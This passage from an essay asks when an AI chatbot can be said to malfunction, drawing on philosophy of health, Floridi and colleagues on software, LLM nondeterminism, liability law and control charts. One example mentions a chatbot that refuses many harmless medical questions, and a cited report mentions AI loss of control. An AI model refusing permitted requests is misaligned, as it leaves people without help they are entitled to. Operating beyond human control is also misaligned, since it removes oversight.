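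Kingma argues that the words "natural", "uniform" and "design" in Boorse's definition do not exclude such groups either. People with a genetic syndrome can resemble one another closely, so uniformity does not rule them out. Being common cannot be the test, since short-sightedness is common and queen bees are rare. "Design" would probably need support from evolutionary history, which Boorse considers irrelevant to health. Kingma then imagines a rival theory that differs from Boorse's only in grouping people by sexual orientation as well as by age and sex. Homosexuality is a disease on Boorse's theory, though for Boorse that does not make it bad or in need of treatment. On the rival theory it is healthy, and according to Kingma no empirical fact decides between the two theories.

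Several philosophers have tried to answer the charge of circularity. *Health and Reference Classes* (2020) argues that the charge rests on excessive methodological demands, and that a naturalist need not accept that personal or cultural values separate health from pathology. Jakub Wiśniewski proposed a value-free rule: a class qualifies as a reference class if the features its members share do not reduce their prospects of survival and reproduction below the species average. *A note on being healthy* (Kingma 2012) points out that women outlive men in nearly all human societies, which makes it doubtful that men would qualify.

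Medical practice gives Kingma some support. *Reference-Class Problems Are Real* (2024) finds that, when diagnosing low bone density in children, physicians adjust the comparison group according to what they already know about health and disease. They therefore use a judgment about health to choose the comparison group, which is the circularity Kingma described.

Kingma has also asked whether the comparison should be with others in the same situation. Thorell retells the example of Carol, whose digestion almost stops while she exercises, which is healthy because anybody's would. But if Carol swallows a poison that paralyzes her digestive system, it also responds as anybody's would, and she is not healthy. Thorell notes elsewhere that scurvy is likewise a typical response to a lack of vitamin C.

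Hausman replied that losing an ability can be normal in some situation even though lacking it is not. Most people have not swallowed the poison, and Carol's digestive system can do very little compared with theirs. Kingma answered in 2016 that comparing with the whole class gives the wrong result for ordinary processes such as sleep and those involved in reproduction. Thorell sides with Hausman.

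A chatbot can be in Carol's position if some odd string of characters always makes it reply with gibberish. Gibberish is typical of its replies to that string but very unusual among its replies in general. Hausman's answer would help if the string did lasting damage, say by corrupting notes that the chatbot keeps between conversations. Without such damage, the chatbot has the same abilities and tendencies as before, including the tendency to reply to that string with gibberish.

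### Outputs, inputs and rival models

For an AI system, frequency can mean the probability of a single output, the share of inputs on which the system errs, or how one model performs compared with others. The last two are closest to what Boorse had in mind, and Kingma's problem applies to them too.

The chatbot that gets 20% of station dates wrong counts as malfunctioning under a frequency test if its error rate is more than two standard deviations worse than the mean of its reference class. The other figures are invented.

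| Reference class | Mean error rate | Standard deviation | Position of the 20% chatbot | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same chatbot on earlier days | 20% | 0.4 points | At the mean | Normal |
| All chatbots on the market | 12% | 3 points | 2.7 deviations worse | Malfunction |
| Chatbots small enough to run on a phone | 24% | 4 points | 1 deviation better | Normal |
| Chatbots that look dates up online | 2% | 1 point | 18 deviations worse | Malfunction |

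The chatbot and its mistakes are the same in every row. Its maker would probably prefer the comparison with phone-sized chatbots, and may be right. A buyer who wanted a chatbot that runs on a phone has no complaint if it does better than most phone-sized chatbots. But "chatbots too small to know about stations" could also be a class like heavy drinkers, whose members all do badly for the same reason.

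Comparison with rivals also has the odd result that a chatbot can start to malfunction because its rivals improved. Suppose the makers of the other phone-sized chatbots reduce their mean error rate to 10%, with the same standard deviation. The chatbot with a 20% error rate is now 2.5 standard deviations worse than the mean, so it counts as malfunctioning, even though its weights, its servers and its users' questions have not changed. Comparing a system with its own past, which is the idea behind manufacturers' control charts, avoids this problem, but a chatbot that had been bad from the start would pass.

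The small number of comparable chatbots is also a practical obstacle. Boorse could rely on millions of people of the same age and sex, but a class of comparable chatbots might have 40 members, and 2.3% of 40 is less than one.

### Improbable outputs and untypical ones

It is tempting to apply the criterion to single outputs, because a language model supplies the probabilities itself. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. If a sound answer has 200 tokens and they average 0.5 each (strictly, a geometric mean), its probability is

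$$0.5^{200} = 2^{-200} \approx 6 \times 10^{-61}$$

A chatbot's long answer can be sound even though the chatbot will almost certainly never give exactly that answer again. So many long answers are possible that almost any one of them is extremely improbable, like any particular order of a shuffled deck of cards. A garbled reply of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.001, has a probability of $10^{-30}$, which can be far higher than the probability of a long, sound answer.

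Length is part of the problem, and it is easier to correct for with surprisal, defined as $-\log_2 p$ and measured in bits. The sound answer has a surprisal of 200 bits, or 1 bit per token, and the garbled one about 100 bits, or 10 per token, so the average per token ranks them sensibly. However, a lower average does not always mean a healthier output.

If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely single sequence of 100 flips is all heads, with a probability of $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000. Any particular sequence with ten tails is about 3.5 billion times less likely. But there are about 17 trillion sequences with ten tails and only one with none, so 100 flips will usually produce around ten tails. The number will be between 5 and 15 about 94% of the time. All heads would be surprising, even though no other single sequence is more probable.

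Information theorists express this with the notion of typicality. The entropy $H$ of a process is the surprisal per step that it produces on average. A sequence of $n$ steps is typical, within a chosen margin $\varepsilon$, if its own average is close to that figure:

$$\left| -\frac{1}{n}\log_2 p(x_1,\dots,x_n) - H \right| \le \varepsilon$$

For the coin, $H$ is about 0.47 bits per flip. A sequence with ten tails is typical because its average surprisal is also 0.47, while all heads is not typical because its average is 0.15. In text, some words are much easier to predict than others, so the expected surprisal has to be calculated separately at each token.

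Testing for typicality can catch failures that a search for improbable outputs would miss. Suppose a chatbot gets stuck repeating a phrase, and the model gives each further token a probability of 0.99. Two hundred such tokens have a combined probability of about 0.13, which is very high for a text of that length. But their surprisal averages only about 0.015 bits per token, so the output is atypical if ordinary answers average 1 bit.

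An untypical output is unusual, but not necessarily a malfunction. A working coin will, very rarely, come up heads 100 times in a row. Conversely, the wrong year 1847 is not unusual, since the weights gave it a probability of 0.18. Typicality also depends on which probabilities are used. If a wrong server setting distorts the probabilities and the software draws from them, the garbled text may be typical of the distorted distribution. An engineer who used the faulty server's probabilities might find nothing unusual, and would have to score the text on a correctly configured server to see the problem.

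### Failure as a long-run rate

Safety engineers are mostly interested in how often a system fails over its working life. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, gives a definition for machine-learning models in aircraft. Let $f(x)$ be the model's response to input $x$, let $\Pr(x)$ be the probability that this input occurs, and let $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ be 1 if the response is incorrect and 0 if it is correct. The probability of failure is then

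$$\sum_{x} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x)$$

This is the share of incorrect responses that the model would give over an endless run of inputs. Only the inputs are random, because Pai assumes a model that has stopped learning and always responds to the same input in the same way. If it is wrong about an image once, it will be wrong about it every time. For a chatbot that draws its words at random, the 1 or 0 would have to be replaced by the probability of a wrong answer to that question.

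Aviation guidelines avoid failure probabilities for conventional software and rely on a rigorous development process to find and correct mistakes. Pai expects regulators to require failure probabilities for machine-learning components. The limits depend on how bad the effects would be, much as in Schwartz's proposal. A "minor" failure condition, such as one that slightly increases the crew's workload, may occur with a probability of up to 1 in 1,000 per flight hour, and more serious ones must be rarer.

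Because the failure rate depends on $\Pr(x)$, it varies with what users ask as well as with the model. Suppose a chatbot answers 20% of questions about small stations and 2% of questions about large ones incorrectly. At a railway museum, where 90% of questions are about small stations, its failure rate is 18.2%. Among commuters, who ask about small stations 10% of the time, it is 3.8%. The same chatbot would therefore exceed a 10% limit at the museum but not among commuters.

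A failure rate also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when they taxi toward a "No Entry" sign. A neural network examines a series of twelve images, and other software confirms the sign if the network detects it in enough of them. Suppose that six are enough, and that two networks each miss the sign in 1% of images. One misses them independently at random, so the chance that it misses seven or more of the twelve is less than one in a hundred billion. The other misses every image of one faded sign and no others, so the system never warns pilots about that sign.

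The rate also doesn't distinguish between causes, because Pai's definition treats every incorrect response as a failure. The station chatbot's count of wrong dates in 10,000 answers typically varies by chance by about 40 in either direction, so nobody would notice the misconfigured server's 4 garbled answers in the total. They would be visible in a separate count of answers with stray characters, which would rise from 0 to 4.

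## Faulty designs and faulty copies

Comparing a chatbot with its rivals has odd results partly because the rivals are different products. Someone whose toaster failed would more naturally try another of the same model. If the other one works, the first is broken, and if no toaster of that model works, the design is bad. This comparison is harder with software, because every copy of a program contains the same instructions, and every copy of a language model has the same weights. Some philosophers have concluded that software can hardly malfunction at all.

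### Dysfunction and misfunction

*On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) begins with ordinary products. A camera model is a type, and the individual cameras are its instances. An instance dysfunctions if it does its job badly or not at all, as when a camera takes only blurred pictures. It misfunctions if it does its job but also has some unintended bad effect, as when a camera takes good pictures but gets hot enough to burn the photographer.

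An instance dysfunctions if and only if it performs its function less reliably or less effectively than one justifiably expects of instances of its type. A starter motor with a few missing teeth is unreliable, because it usually starts the car but fails whenever the gap lines up with the flywheel. A cracked windshield wiper is ineffective, because it moves every time but leaves streaks. Dysfunction depends on what the thing can do rather than on how one attempt turns out, so an anti-aircraft missile in perfect order can still miss. The function also has to be one that the designer intended or that common usage sanctions, so a telephone does not dysfunction by being a poor doorstop.

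A cheap dart gun that often misses is not dysfunctional if it hits as often as other guns of its type. By the same standard, the station chatbot is not dysfunctional, because every copy gets 20% of dates wrong. Floridi and colleagues add that nobody should compare a broken dart gun only with other broken ones, which is the reference-class problem again. They postpone the question of what makes an expectation justified.

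A whole type of artifact can perform its function poorly. If a company sells a ballpoint pen that barely writes on most paper, the individual pens do not dysfunction, since each writes as well as pens of that type can. Floridi and colleagues would blame the design, though they would hesitate to say the pens are functioning properly.

The overheating camera comes from a real recall of Olympus film cameras with defective flash circuits. Floridi and colleagues treat safety as a constraint on how the camera does its job, not as part of its function. If the function were to take pictures without hurting anyone, the hot camera would dysfunction, but they argue that the description of the function would then never end, because it would also have to exclude smoke, distracting noises, foul smells and every other nuisance. For a chatbot, answering the question would be the function, and not insulting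 the person who asked would be a constraint.

An instance misfunctions if using it has a side effect that gives people a reason not to use it, and normal instances of its type do not have that effect. The usual cause is a dysfunctional part, such as a failed seal in a water heater that leaks carbon monoxide. A type misfunctions if its instances typically have such a side effect and comparable types with the same function could in principle avoid it. For example, one gas range scorched the kitchen floor because its maker had not fitted an adequate heat shield. No part had failed, and replacing the range with another of the same type would not have helped.

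### Avoidable effects

Gasoline cars pollute the air, which is an unintended bad effect, yet people do not usually say that every gasoline car is malfunctioning. Perhaps this is because all such cars pollute, whereas most ovens do not damage the floor. Floridi and colleagues think this explanation is on the right track, but that how many products have the effect is not what matters.

They also consider the philosopher Maarten Franssen's definition, on which a thing malfunctions if some feature gives people who want its intended result a reason not to use it. This definition would count every car as malfunctioning, because pollution is a reason not to drive. Requiring a decisive reason would exclude too much, because a horrible squeal is plainly a malfunction, yet many people would keep driving a car that had one.

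Floridi and colleagues count a bad effect as a misfunction if it is avoidable. An oven that scorches the floor is misfunctioning, because ovens can cook without doing that. A gasoline engine that pollutes is not, because it cannot burn gasoline without polluting. An effect is avoidable only if there is an alternative that is about as useful and available without extraordinary effort. Cleaner cars were becoming available at comparable cost when they wrote, and they thought people might come to regard pollution as a misfunction.

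This test can contradict the frequency criterion. Suppose that 39 of the 40 chatbots on the market occasionally add a stranger's phone number, memorized from the training text, to an otherwise good answer. The remaining chatbot never does this, costs no more and answers just as well. Revealing phone numbers is normal for chatbots, but the remaining one shows that it is avoidable, so the other 39 types all misfunction.

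Under the test, as under a comparison with rivals, a product can start to misfunction without changing. This is less strange when the product being judged is a type of car rather than a single car, because the designers of next year's model can act on the judgment.

Claims that an error is unavoidable deserve some suspicion, since they suit whoever made the product. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) cites Helen Nissenbaum's account of how programmers come to see bugs as "natural hazards of any substantial system". As norms change and debugging tools improve, a bug once considered inevitable can come to count as negligence. People can excuse machine-learning models' errors in the same way, because even the best-trained models are imperfect, and then nobody takes responsibility for the harm.

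The station chatbot's developers could make this excuse. They may be unable to get the overall error rate below 20% by training alone, but they could probably correct the date of any particular station tomorrow. A version that looks dates up online might be wrong only 2% of the time. Whether that version is a comparable alternative depends on how long the lookup takes and whether people want to use the chatbot on a train with no signal.

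The test works less well for trade-offs. One chatbot might refuse many harmless medical questions, while another answers some dangerous ones. Each lacks the other's flaw, so by the definition both types misfunction. Floridi and colleagues anticipate such cases and say that each design should be compared with one that has neither flaw. But it may be impossible to build a chatbot that always tells dangerous questions from harmless ones. In that case, designers can avoid one flaw only by accepting the other, and it is doubtful that either should count as a misfunction.

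### Why software might be unable to malfunction

Floridi and colleagues apply their definitions to software and argue that a copy of a program cannot dysfunction, because it can be less reliable or effective than other copies only if the hardware differs. If a scratch on a disc corrupts an instruction, it is debatable whether the software has malfunctioned or only the disc. Suppose a programmer means to write a program that multiplies two numbers but accidentally writes one that adds them. The programmer has made an error, but according to Floridi and colleagues, we should strictly judge each copy as an adding program, and each copy adds perfectly.

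The same reasoning applies if the programmer wrote correct code but a faulty compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, mistranslated it. The malfunction is then the compiler's, and because the compiler is also software, its fault is a design error.

A copy cannot misfunction either. In 2008 an update to the online game *EVE Online* used a file called boot.ini, the same name as a file the operating system needs to start. Several thousand computers would no longer start. This was a serious side effect, but every copy of the update had the same flaw, so there was no normal copy to compare them with.

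Floridi and colleagues illustrate the misfunction of a whole type with a version of Microsoft Word that restarts whenever somebody types in a left-to-right language, switches to a right-to-left one and indents the text. This version misfunctions if a comparable word processor does not restart. If Word were the only word processor, one could still compare it with a possible program that meets the same requirements without restarting. But they call this a loose sense of malfunction, because the trouble always comes from the design or the specification.

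If Floridi and colleagues are right that copies of a program cannot fall short of their type, Ruth Millikan was wrong to hold that members of any functional category can be defective, since programs have functions. The argument that copies do not differ is fairly strong. The further step of judging the faulty program as an adding program is weaker, because if what a program does were always the standard for what it should do, no program could be wrong. A pen that cannot write is likewise not a sound example of a stick, and Floridi and colleagues do not say that it is. The conclusion about copies does not depend on that step.

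Fresco and Primiero's *Miscomputation* (2013) had already proposed a broader term, "miscomputation", which covers design errors as well as malfunctions in the usual sense. The paper builds on a distinction Alan Turing drew in 1950. A machine makes an error of functioning if it does not carry out its instructions, and an error of conclusion if it carries them out but does not accomplish the task. The following table shows the resulting classification, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, with invented examples from a chatbot service added.

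| Miscomputation | What has gone wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | The requirements are inconsistent | The chatbot must answer every question and must refuse medical ones |
| Failure | The design or program does not meet the requirements | A search tool that should fetch the newest page fetches the oldest |
| Slip | The code breaks a rule of the programming language | The code uses a variable before giving it a value |
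| Operational malfunction | The hardware does not carry out the program | A damaged memory chip alters a number |

Dewhurst (2020) argues in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation* that even the last row contains no errors of computation. An AND gate is a component that gives a signal only when both of its inputs are on. Suppose a change in its sensitivity to voltage makes it give a signal when either input is on. Dewhurst accepts that the gate is broken, but holds that computing, in the sense at issue, is only responding to inputs as one's physical structure dictates, which the gate still does. Dewhurst sees no need for a category beyond hardware faults and design errors. People can still use the word "miscomputation" informally, so the dispute is partly verbal for an engineer, who would look for the cause in the hardware or the design on either view.

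*Software Never Fails*, a post on the engineering blog Entropic Thoughts, defends a similar view for practical reasons. It defines a failure as an event in which a component stops doing what its designers made it to do, as when a capacitor begins to bulge. A design error, by contrast, is present from the start. On the Mars Climate Orbiter, a spacecraft that burned up in 1999, one module measured force in pounds and the rest in newtons, but no module stopped working as designed during the flight. The blogger also asked a language model for ten famous software accidents and got a list that repeated one of them. The post classifies the repetition as something built into the model, not as a failure.

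The distinction affects whether a backup will help. Two database servers that each fail in 20% of years will both fail in only 4%, if their failures are independent. But if the servers fail because a bug fills the disk with logs, the backup has the same bug. A second copy of a chatbot is an equally poor check on the first. If a chatbot gets each station right on four tries out of five, two independent tries will both be wrong 4% of the time. If it instead always gets the same fifth of stations wrong, the second copy will get them wrong too, so both will be wrong 20% of the time.

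### Who controls the software

de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reply that the argument against software malfunction rests on two false presuppositions. They call the first "complete control", the idea that engineers fully determine a machine's behavior through the software they write. The other is "self-containedness", the idea that a piece of software is a single unit, complete in itself. Engineers lack complete control because software has become too complex for any technique to find every fault in it reliably. And software is not self-contained, because many people and activities now play a part in creating and running it. A digital product can therefore perform badly even though no hardware has failed and nobody has made a design error.

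They are also concerned with blame, because if every software problem other than a hardware failure is a design error, software engineers have wider responsibilities than the makers of other products. Understanding Software's *Publication* (2025), a short summary of the paper, adds that there is generally no single clear answer to what failed, why it failed or who could have anticipated it.

The point about complexity does more to excuse the engineers than to show that software can malfunction. Nobody may be morally to blame for a fault that nobody could have found, but the fault can still be in the design. The point about self-containedness is a stronger objection to Floridi and colleagues, as one famous accident illustrates.

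In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on all of its servers except one. Petricek (2017), in *Miscomputation in software*, describes how the firm had reused a switch that once activated code it no longer wanted. When the switch was turned on, the updated servers ran the new routine, but the remaining server ran the old one and issued millions of erroneous trades. The firm lost $440 million in less than 45 minutes. Each program ran as written, and *Software Never Fails* concludes that nothing was broken. But one server behaved differently from the others that were supposed to do the same job. If the instance is the server as installed, and not the code, that server was as dysfunctional as a starter motor with missing teeth.

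The misconfigured chatbot server is like a toaster with a bent lever. Its weights and programs are the same as those on the other servers, and only a setting differs. We call the toaster broken because we hold it to the design it was supposed to have, and there is no obvious reason to treat the server differently. If a different setting made a different design, the server would be a perfect copy of a bad design, and the only one. But then a bent lever would also make a different design, and nothing would ever be dysfunctional.

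### Weights that nobody wrote

Half of Floridi and colleagues' argument fits a trained model well. If the weights favor the wrong answer about goldfish, they do so in every copy, so there is no normal copy to use as a standard. The other half, which traces the error to somebody's design, is harder to apply. The programmer who wanted to multiply typed a plus sign, and a colleague could point to it. Nobody typed a language model's weights, so they contain no mistake of that kind.

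Sometimes the coding error is further back, in the program that trains the model. *Distortion and Faults in Machine Learning Software* (Nakajima, 2019) proposes that faults in this program show up as distortions in the trained model, and demonstrates the idea with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Suppose a line of code makes a training program accidentally skip every page that contains a table, and most station dates are in tables. The resulting chatbot gets dates wrong because of that line, and the training program is like the faulty compiler. Another chatbot might make exactly the same errors because a sound training program gave it text full of wrong dates, and nobody could tell from the answers which chatbot was which.

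The chatbot that learned from bad text is a less clear case. Petricek's paper is largely a dialogue between a fictional teacher and pupils, who discuss an incident from January 2016. Google Translate had begun translating the Ukrainian word for Russia as "Mordor", the evil realm in Tolkien's novels, and the name of Russia's foreign minister as "sad little horse". It had picked up the language that some Ukrainians used after Russia annexed Crimea. One pupil denies that this was a real error, because the software followed the specification of its learning algorithm. Another thinks the specification must have been to translate accurately, and gets the reply that this is a marketing slogan.

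The teacher suggests looking at how Google fixed the problem. A third pupil concludes that if the team only removed the offending text, the program had received bad input and was not at fault, but if the team had to change the algorithm, the design was mistaken. Somebody in the dialogue objects that it would be strange if the diagnosis depended on the repair. This seems right, particularly because either repair might have worked. The reply is that if training data are separate from the program, they need their own specification.

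A specification for data would help with some cases. If a developer orders text from encyclopedias and receives text from joke websites, the material is faulty, as a delivery of bad steel would be. But if the developer wants a broad sample of what people have written and gets one, the sample includes the goldfish story, because people often repeat it. The data meet the specification, the training program has no bugs, and the weights still give the wrong answer.

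One can still call this a design error in a trained model, but the term no longer refers to a slip that somebody made at a particular point. The developers chose the data, the training method and the tests that the model had to pass before release. Calling the design bad means that they should have chosen differently, which is plausible only if a better option was reasonably available.

The definitions of Floridi and colleagues do not quite give this result, because they apply avoidability only to side effects. If the chatbot's function is to answer correctly, a false answer is a failure to perform that function, not a side effect, so the type does not misfunction. No copy dysfunctions either, since every copy fails equally, like the pen that barely writes. If the chatbot's function were instead to hold a conversation, the false answer would be a side effect, and the type could misfunction.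 It is hard to believe that whether the chatbot malfunctions depends on how somebody words its function.

Floridi and colleagues offer a better solution when they discuss a camera model that never takes pictures. No individual camera dysfunctions relative to its own model, but one may say that the model dysfunctions relative to the more general type "camera". Similarly, a chatbot that is wrong about goldfish can dysfunction as a chatbot even though all its copies give the same answer. Judging whether it does requires a view about what one can justifiably expect of chatbots. How most chatbots perform is some evidence about that, and so is how well the best affordable one performs.

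### Identical weights, different answers

Copies of a language model also behave less alike than the argument assumes. At a temperature of zero, the same question should get the same answer every time, but in practice it often does not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why.

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In the usual format,

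$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

On the left, the computer loses the 0.1 when adding it to a huge number. On the right, the huge numbers cancel first. A language model's scores depend on many additions, and tiny differences in rounding can reverse the ranking of two tokens with nearly equal scores.

Thinking Machines found that the same request can get different answers mainly because the number of requests a server is handling varies. A server processes requests in batches, which vary in size with how busy it is, and the software adds numbers in a different order depending on the batch size. A user's answer can therefore change because of how many other people are asking questions, although no information passes between them. A common explanation is that a chip does many calculations at once and they finish in an unpredictable order, but this is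 not the main cause. If a server receives exactly the same set of requests twice, the model's computation gives exactly the same results.

Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, a model with public weights, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the researchers replaced the relevant routines with ones that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were the same.

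Hardware and other software can also affect a model's output. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran controlled experiments with different hardware, software and levels of numerical precision to measure when a model's outputs diverge. They propose storing the weights in a compact 16-bit format but calculating in a more precise 32-bit one.

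None of this has to be a malfunction. Queens is part of New York City, so both versions of Feynman's birthplace are correct. But suppose the scores for 1874 and 1847 are almost equal, and rounding favors the correct year in large batches and the wrong one in small batches. A copy of the chatbot on a quiet server will then get the date wrong more often than a copy on a busy server. The first copy is less reliable, although both have the same weights, programs and kind of chip, and no hardware has failed. Floridi and colleagues allow for differences in hardware, but these copies differ only in how many people are using them.

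They could reply that the sensitivity to batch size is itself a design error, since Thinking Machines showed how to remove it. But removing it makes the software slower. In a test with a smaller Qwen model, the standard software handled 1,000 requests in 26 seconds, while the faster of two consistent versions, which the researchers had not fully optimized, took 42 seconds. Whether software that takes about 60% longer is a comparable alternative depends on the use. A hospital that has to reproduce an old answer during an investigation might accept the delay, but somebody chatting about films might not. Consistency also does not guarantee accuracy, because if the consistent routines happen to produce 1847, every copy will give that wrong answer every time.

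The same small differences can do more damage during training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, and training adjusts its weights according to how good they were. These two steps usually run on different software, which rounds numbers slightly differently. In one of Thinking Machines' experiments, the model's performance collapsed partway through training when the researchers did nothing about this mismatch, but not when they corrected for it statistically or made the two computations agree exactly. So a variation that hardly matters to a user could change the weights, and therefore every copy of the model.

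### Where standards and laws draw the line

Car safety standards contain a related distinction. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning behavior of a car's electrical and electronic systems. It defines malfunctioning behavior as a failure or unintended behavior with respect to the design intent. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has failed but the intended function, or the way engineers implemented it, is inadequate. A hazard falls under ISO 26262 if a camera used for automatic braking loses power, and under ISO 21448 if the camera is working but low sun dazzles it and the car does not brake for a pedestrian.

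ISO 26262 also covers programming errors that every car of a model shares, so the distinction between it and ISO 21448 is not the one between a bad copy and a bad design. A brake controller that adds where its designers meant it to multiply departs from their intent, so it is malfunctioning in the sense of ISO 26262. For Floridi and colleagues, however, each copy adds as it should. A neural network that misses one pedestrian in 10,000 is harder to classify. If the engineers knew the rate and accepted it, the network is doing what they intended, and the problem belongs under ISO 21448. If a bug in the training program raised the rate, the problem would seem to belong under ISO 26262, even if the network misses the same pedestrians.

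American product liability law is closer to Floridi and colleagues' view. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential 1998 summary of the law, a product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, even if the manufacturer was careful. It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and its omission makes the product not reasonably safe. This is essentially the avoidability test with reasonableness added, and the gas range without a proper heat shield would be a clear example. If a court treated a chatbot service as a product, the misconfigured server would resemble a manufacturing defect. Under the Restatement, a person injured by a harmful answer that every copy gives would have to show that the developers could reasonably have built something safer.

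The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It uses the same test for bad copies and bad designs: whether the product provides the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so a chatbot would not become defective just because its rivals had improved. If an "obvious malfunction" in ordinary use caused the damage, courts must presume that the product was defective unless the defendant rebuts this. The directive does not define "malfunction", and a wrong date in a fluent paragraph is hard to describe as an obvious one.

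The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to certain harms, including death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. Because the definition covers incidents as well as malfunctioning, a provider cannot avoid reporting a death by arguing that its system worked as designed. The Commission's draft guidance measures malfunction against the provider's intentions and stated performance, so a flaw in every copy can count as a malfunction if the provider promised something better.

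The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses "malfunction" more broadly still. It divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as effects on the labor market. Malfunctions include unreliable answers and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. Most of these problems would appear in every copy of a model, so Floridi and colleagues would attribute them to its design. The broad category usefully separates harm that the system itself causes from harm that people use it to cause, but it puts the misconfigured server and the badly trained model under one heading.

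## Judging malfunction by the stability of the process

Under the stability criterion, an engineer compares a system with its own past, and an output is a malfunction when the process that generated it has departed from its settled pattern of variation. Comparing a chatbot with its rivals would make the verdict depend on other companies' products, and comparing copies of it would miss any flaw they all share. The stability criterion comes from factories, where Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories wanted to know when a manufacturer should look for trouble and when to leave a machine alone.

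### Common and special causes

Shewhart (1931) begins *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* with an exercise in which a person writes the letter *a* several times and tries to make every one the same. The person will fail because the paper is uneven, the pencil lead varies, and many other things affect the hand. But the letters vary only within a certain range, and they are recognizably different from somebody else's. Shewhart therefore called a phenomenon "controlled" if past experience lets us predict, at least within limits, how it will vary.

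Shewhart attributed the steady variation to a constant system of chance causes. He called any cause outside that system "assignable", meaning that engineers could expect to find and remove it. The statistician W. Edwards Deming called the two kinds common causes and special causes. A common cause affects everyone who works in a system. *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality* (Deming, 1971) lists poor light and unsuitable raw materials among its examples. A special cause affects a particular worker or machine. A process is in statistical control when only common causes remain.

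A process can be in control and still turn out many defects. Deming describes 20 workers who performed the same operation and made about 2% of their items defective. The differences between them were no larger than chance would produce, so 2% was what the system could do, and only management could improve it. In Deming (1975), *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, a worker making wheels is in control but occasionally produces one too unbalanced to sell, and can do nothing about it. If management reduced the average imbalance by a quarter, practically every wheel would pass. Deming also says that a factory can be in control "in a climate of mild but uniform carelessness".

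Like the unbalanced wheels, the station chatbot's wrong dates come from the process as it normally runs. The garbled answers came from a special cause, the wrong setting on one server. Shewhart wrote that results outside the expected limits indicate that "the routine has broken down", which is close to the ordinary idea of a malfunction.

### Control charts

A control chart shows whether a result is outside those limits. An inspector checks $n$ items a day, plots the fraction that are defective, and compares it with the long-run fraction $p$. The usual limits, which Critical Manufacturing's *Fraction Defective (p)*, a help page for factory software, gives in full, are

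$$p \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

with 0 and 1 as the lowest and highest possible values. The square root is the standard deviation of the daily fraction if every item has the same chance of being defective, whatever happens to the others.

Suppose the chatbot answers 1,000 questions about stations every day and gets 20% wrong in the long run. The standard deviation is about 1.3 percentage points, so the limits are 16.2% and 23.8%. A day with 20% or 23% wrong answers raises no alarm. Engineers who rewrote the chatbot's instructions after every day at 23% would be reacting to chance, and Deming warns that such adjustments make results more variable.

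For the garbled answers, suppose that random sampling normally leaves stray characters in 1 answer in 10,000, and that the chatbot gives 100,000 answers a day. The expected number of garbled answers a day is 10, with a standard deviation of about 3.2, so the upper limit is about 19.5. At the misconfigured server's rate of 4 in 10,000, there would be 40, far above the limit. The chart therefore gives an alarm when 4 answers in 10,000 are garbled, but not when a fifth of the dates are wrong.

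The verdict depends on how many items the inspector checks. With only 10,000 answers a day, the upper limit would be just under 4, and chance alone would produce 4 or more garbled answers on about 2% of days. Shewhart gives a similar example from a year of inspections, in which two kinds of apparatus were each about 1% defective on average and each had two months at about 3%. Those two months were outside the limits for the first kind, with about 480 items inspected a month, but inside them for the second, with about 150.

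Shewhart admitted that no theorem could justify setting the limits at three standard deviations in particular, and that only experience could show whether the choice worked. In one test, engineers took 204 measurements of the electrical resistance of a new insulating material and averaged them in groups of four. Several averages fell outside the limits. The engineers found and removed several causes, and a new series stayed inside the limits. Considerable further work found no more causes, so the limits had correctly indicated when to search and when to stop.

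These charts can still give false alarms. Even when nothing has changed, a daily chart like the one for wrong dates will show a point outside its limits about once a year. A news story about one station can also cause a false alarm. If the chatbot always gets that station wrong, hundreds of people may receive the same wrong date on the same day, which violates the formula's assumption that errors occur independently.

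### Stable in one way and unstable in another

A daily error rate does not distinguish a chatbot that gets each station right four times out of five from one that always gets the same fifth of stations wrong. Both are stable in that their results follow the same pattern from day to day. But people also call a system stable if it gives the same answer when somebody repeats a question, or when they reword it.

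These properties can come apart, as the following invented chatbots show. The station opened in 1874.

| Behavior | From day to day | Over repeated runs | Over rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 1874 with a probability of 80%, however the question is worded | Stable | Unstable | Stable odds |
| Always gives 1874 if asked when the station opened, but 1847 if asked for its "opening year" | Stable | Stable | Unstable |
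| Always gives 1874 until an update on Tuesday, and always 1847 afterward | Unstable | Stable | Stable |
| Always gives 1847 | Stable | Stable | Stable |

The last chatbot is stable in every respect and always wrong.

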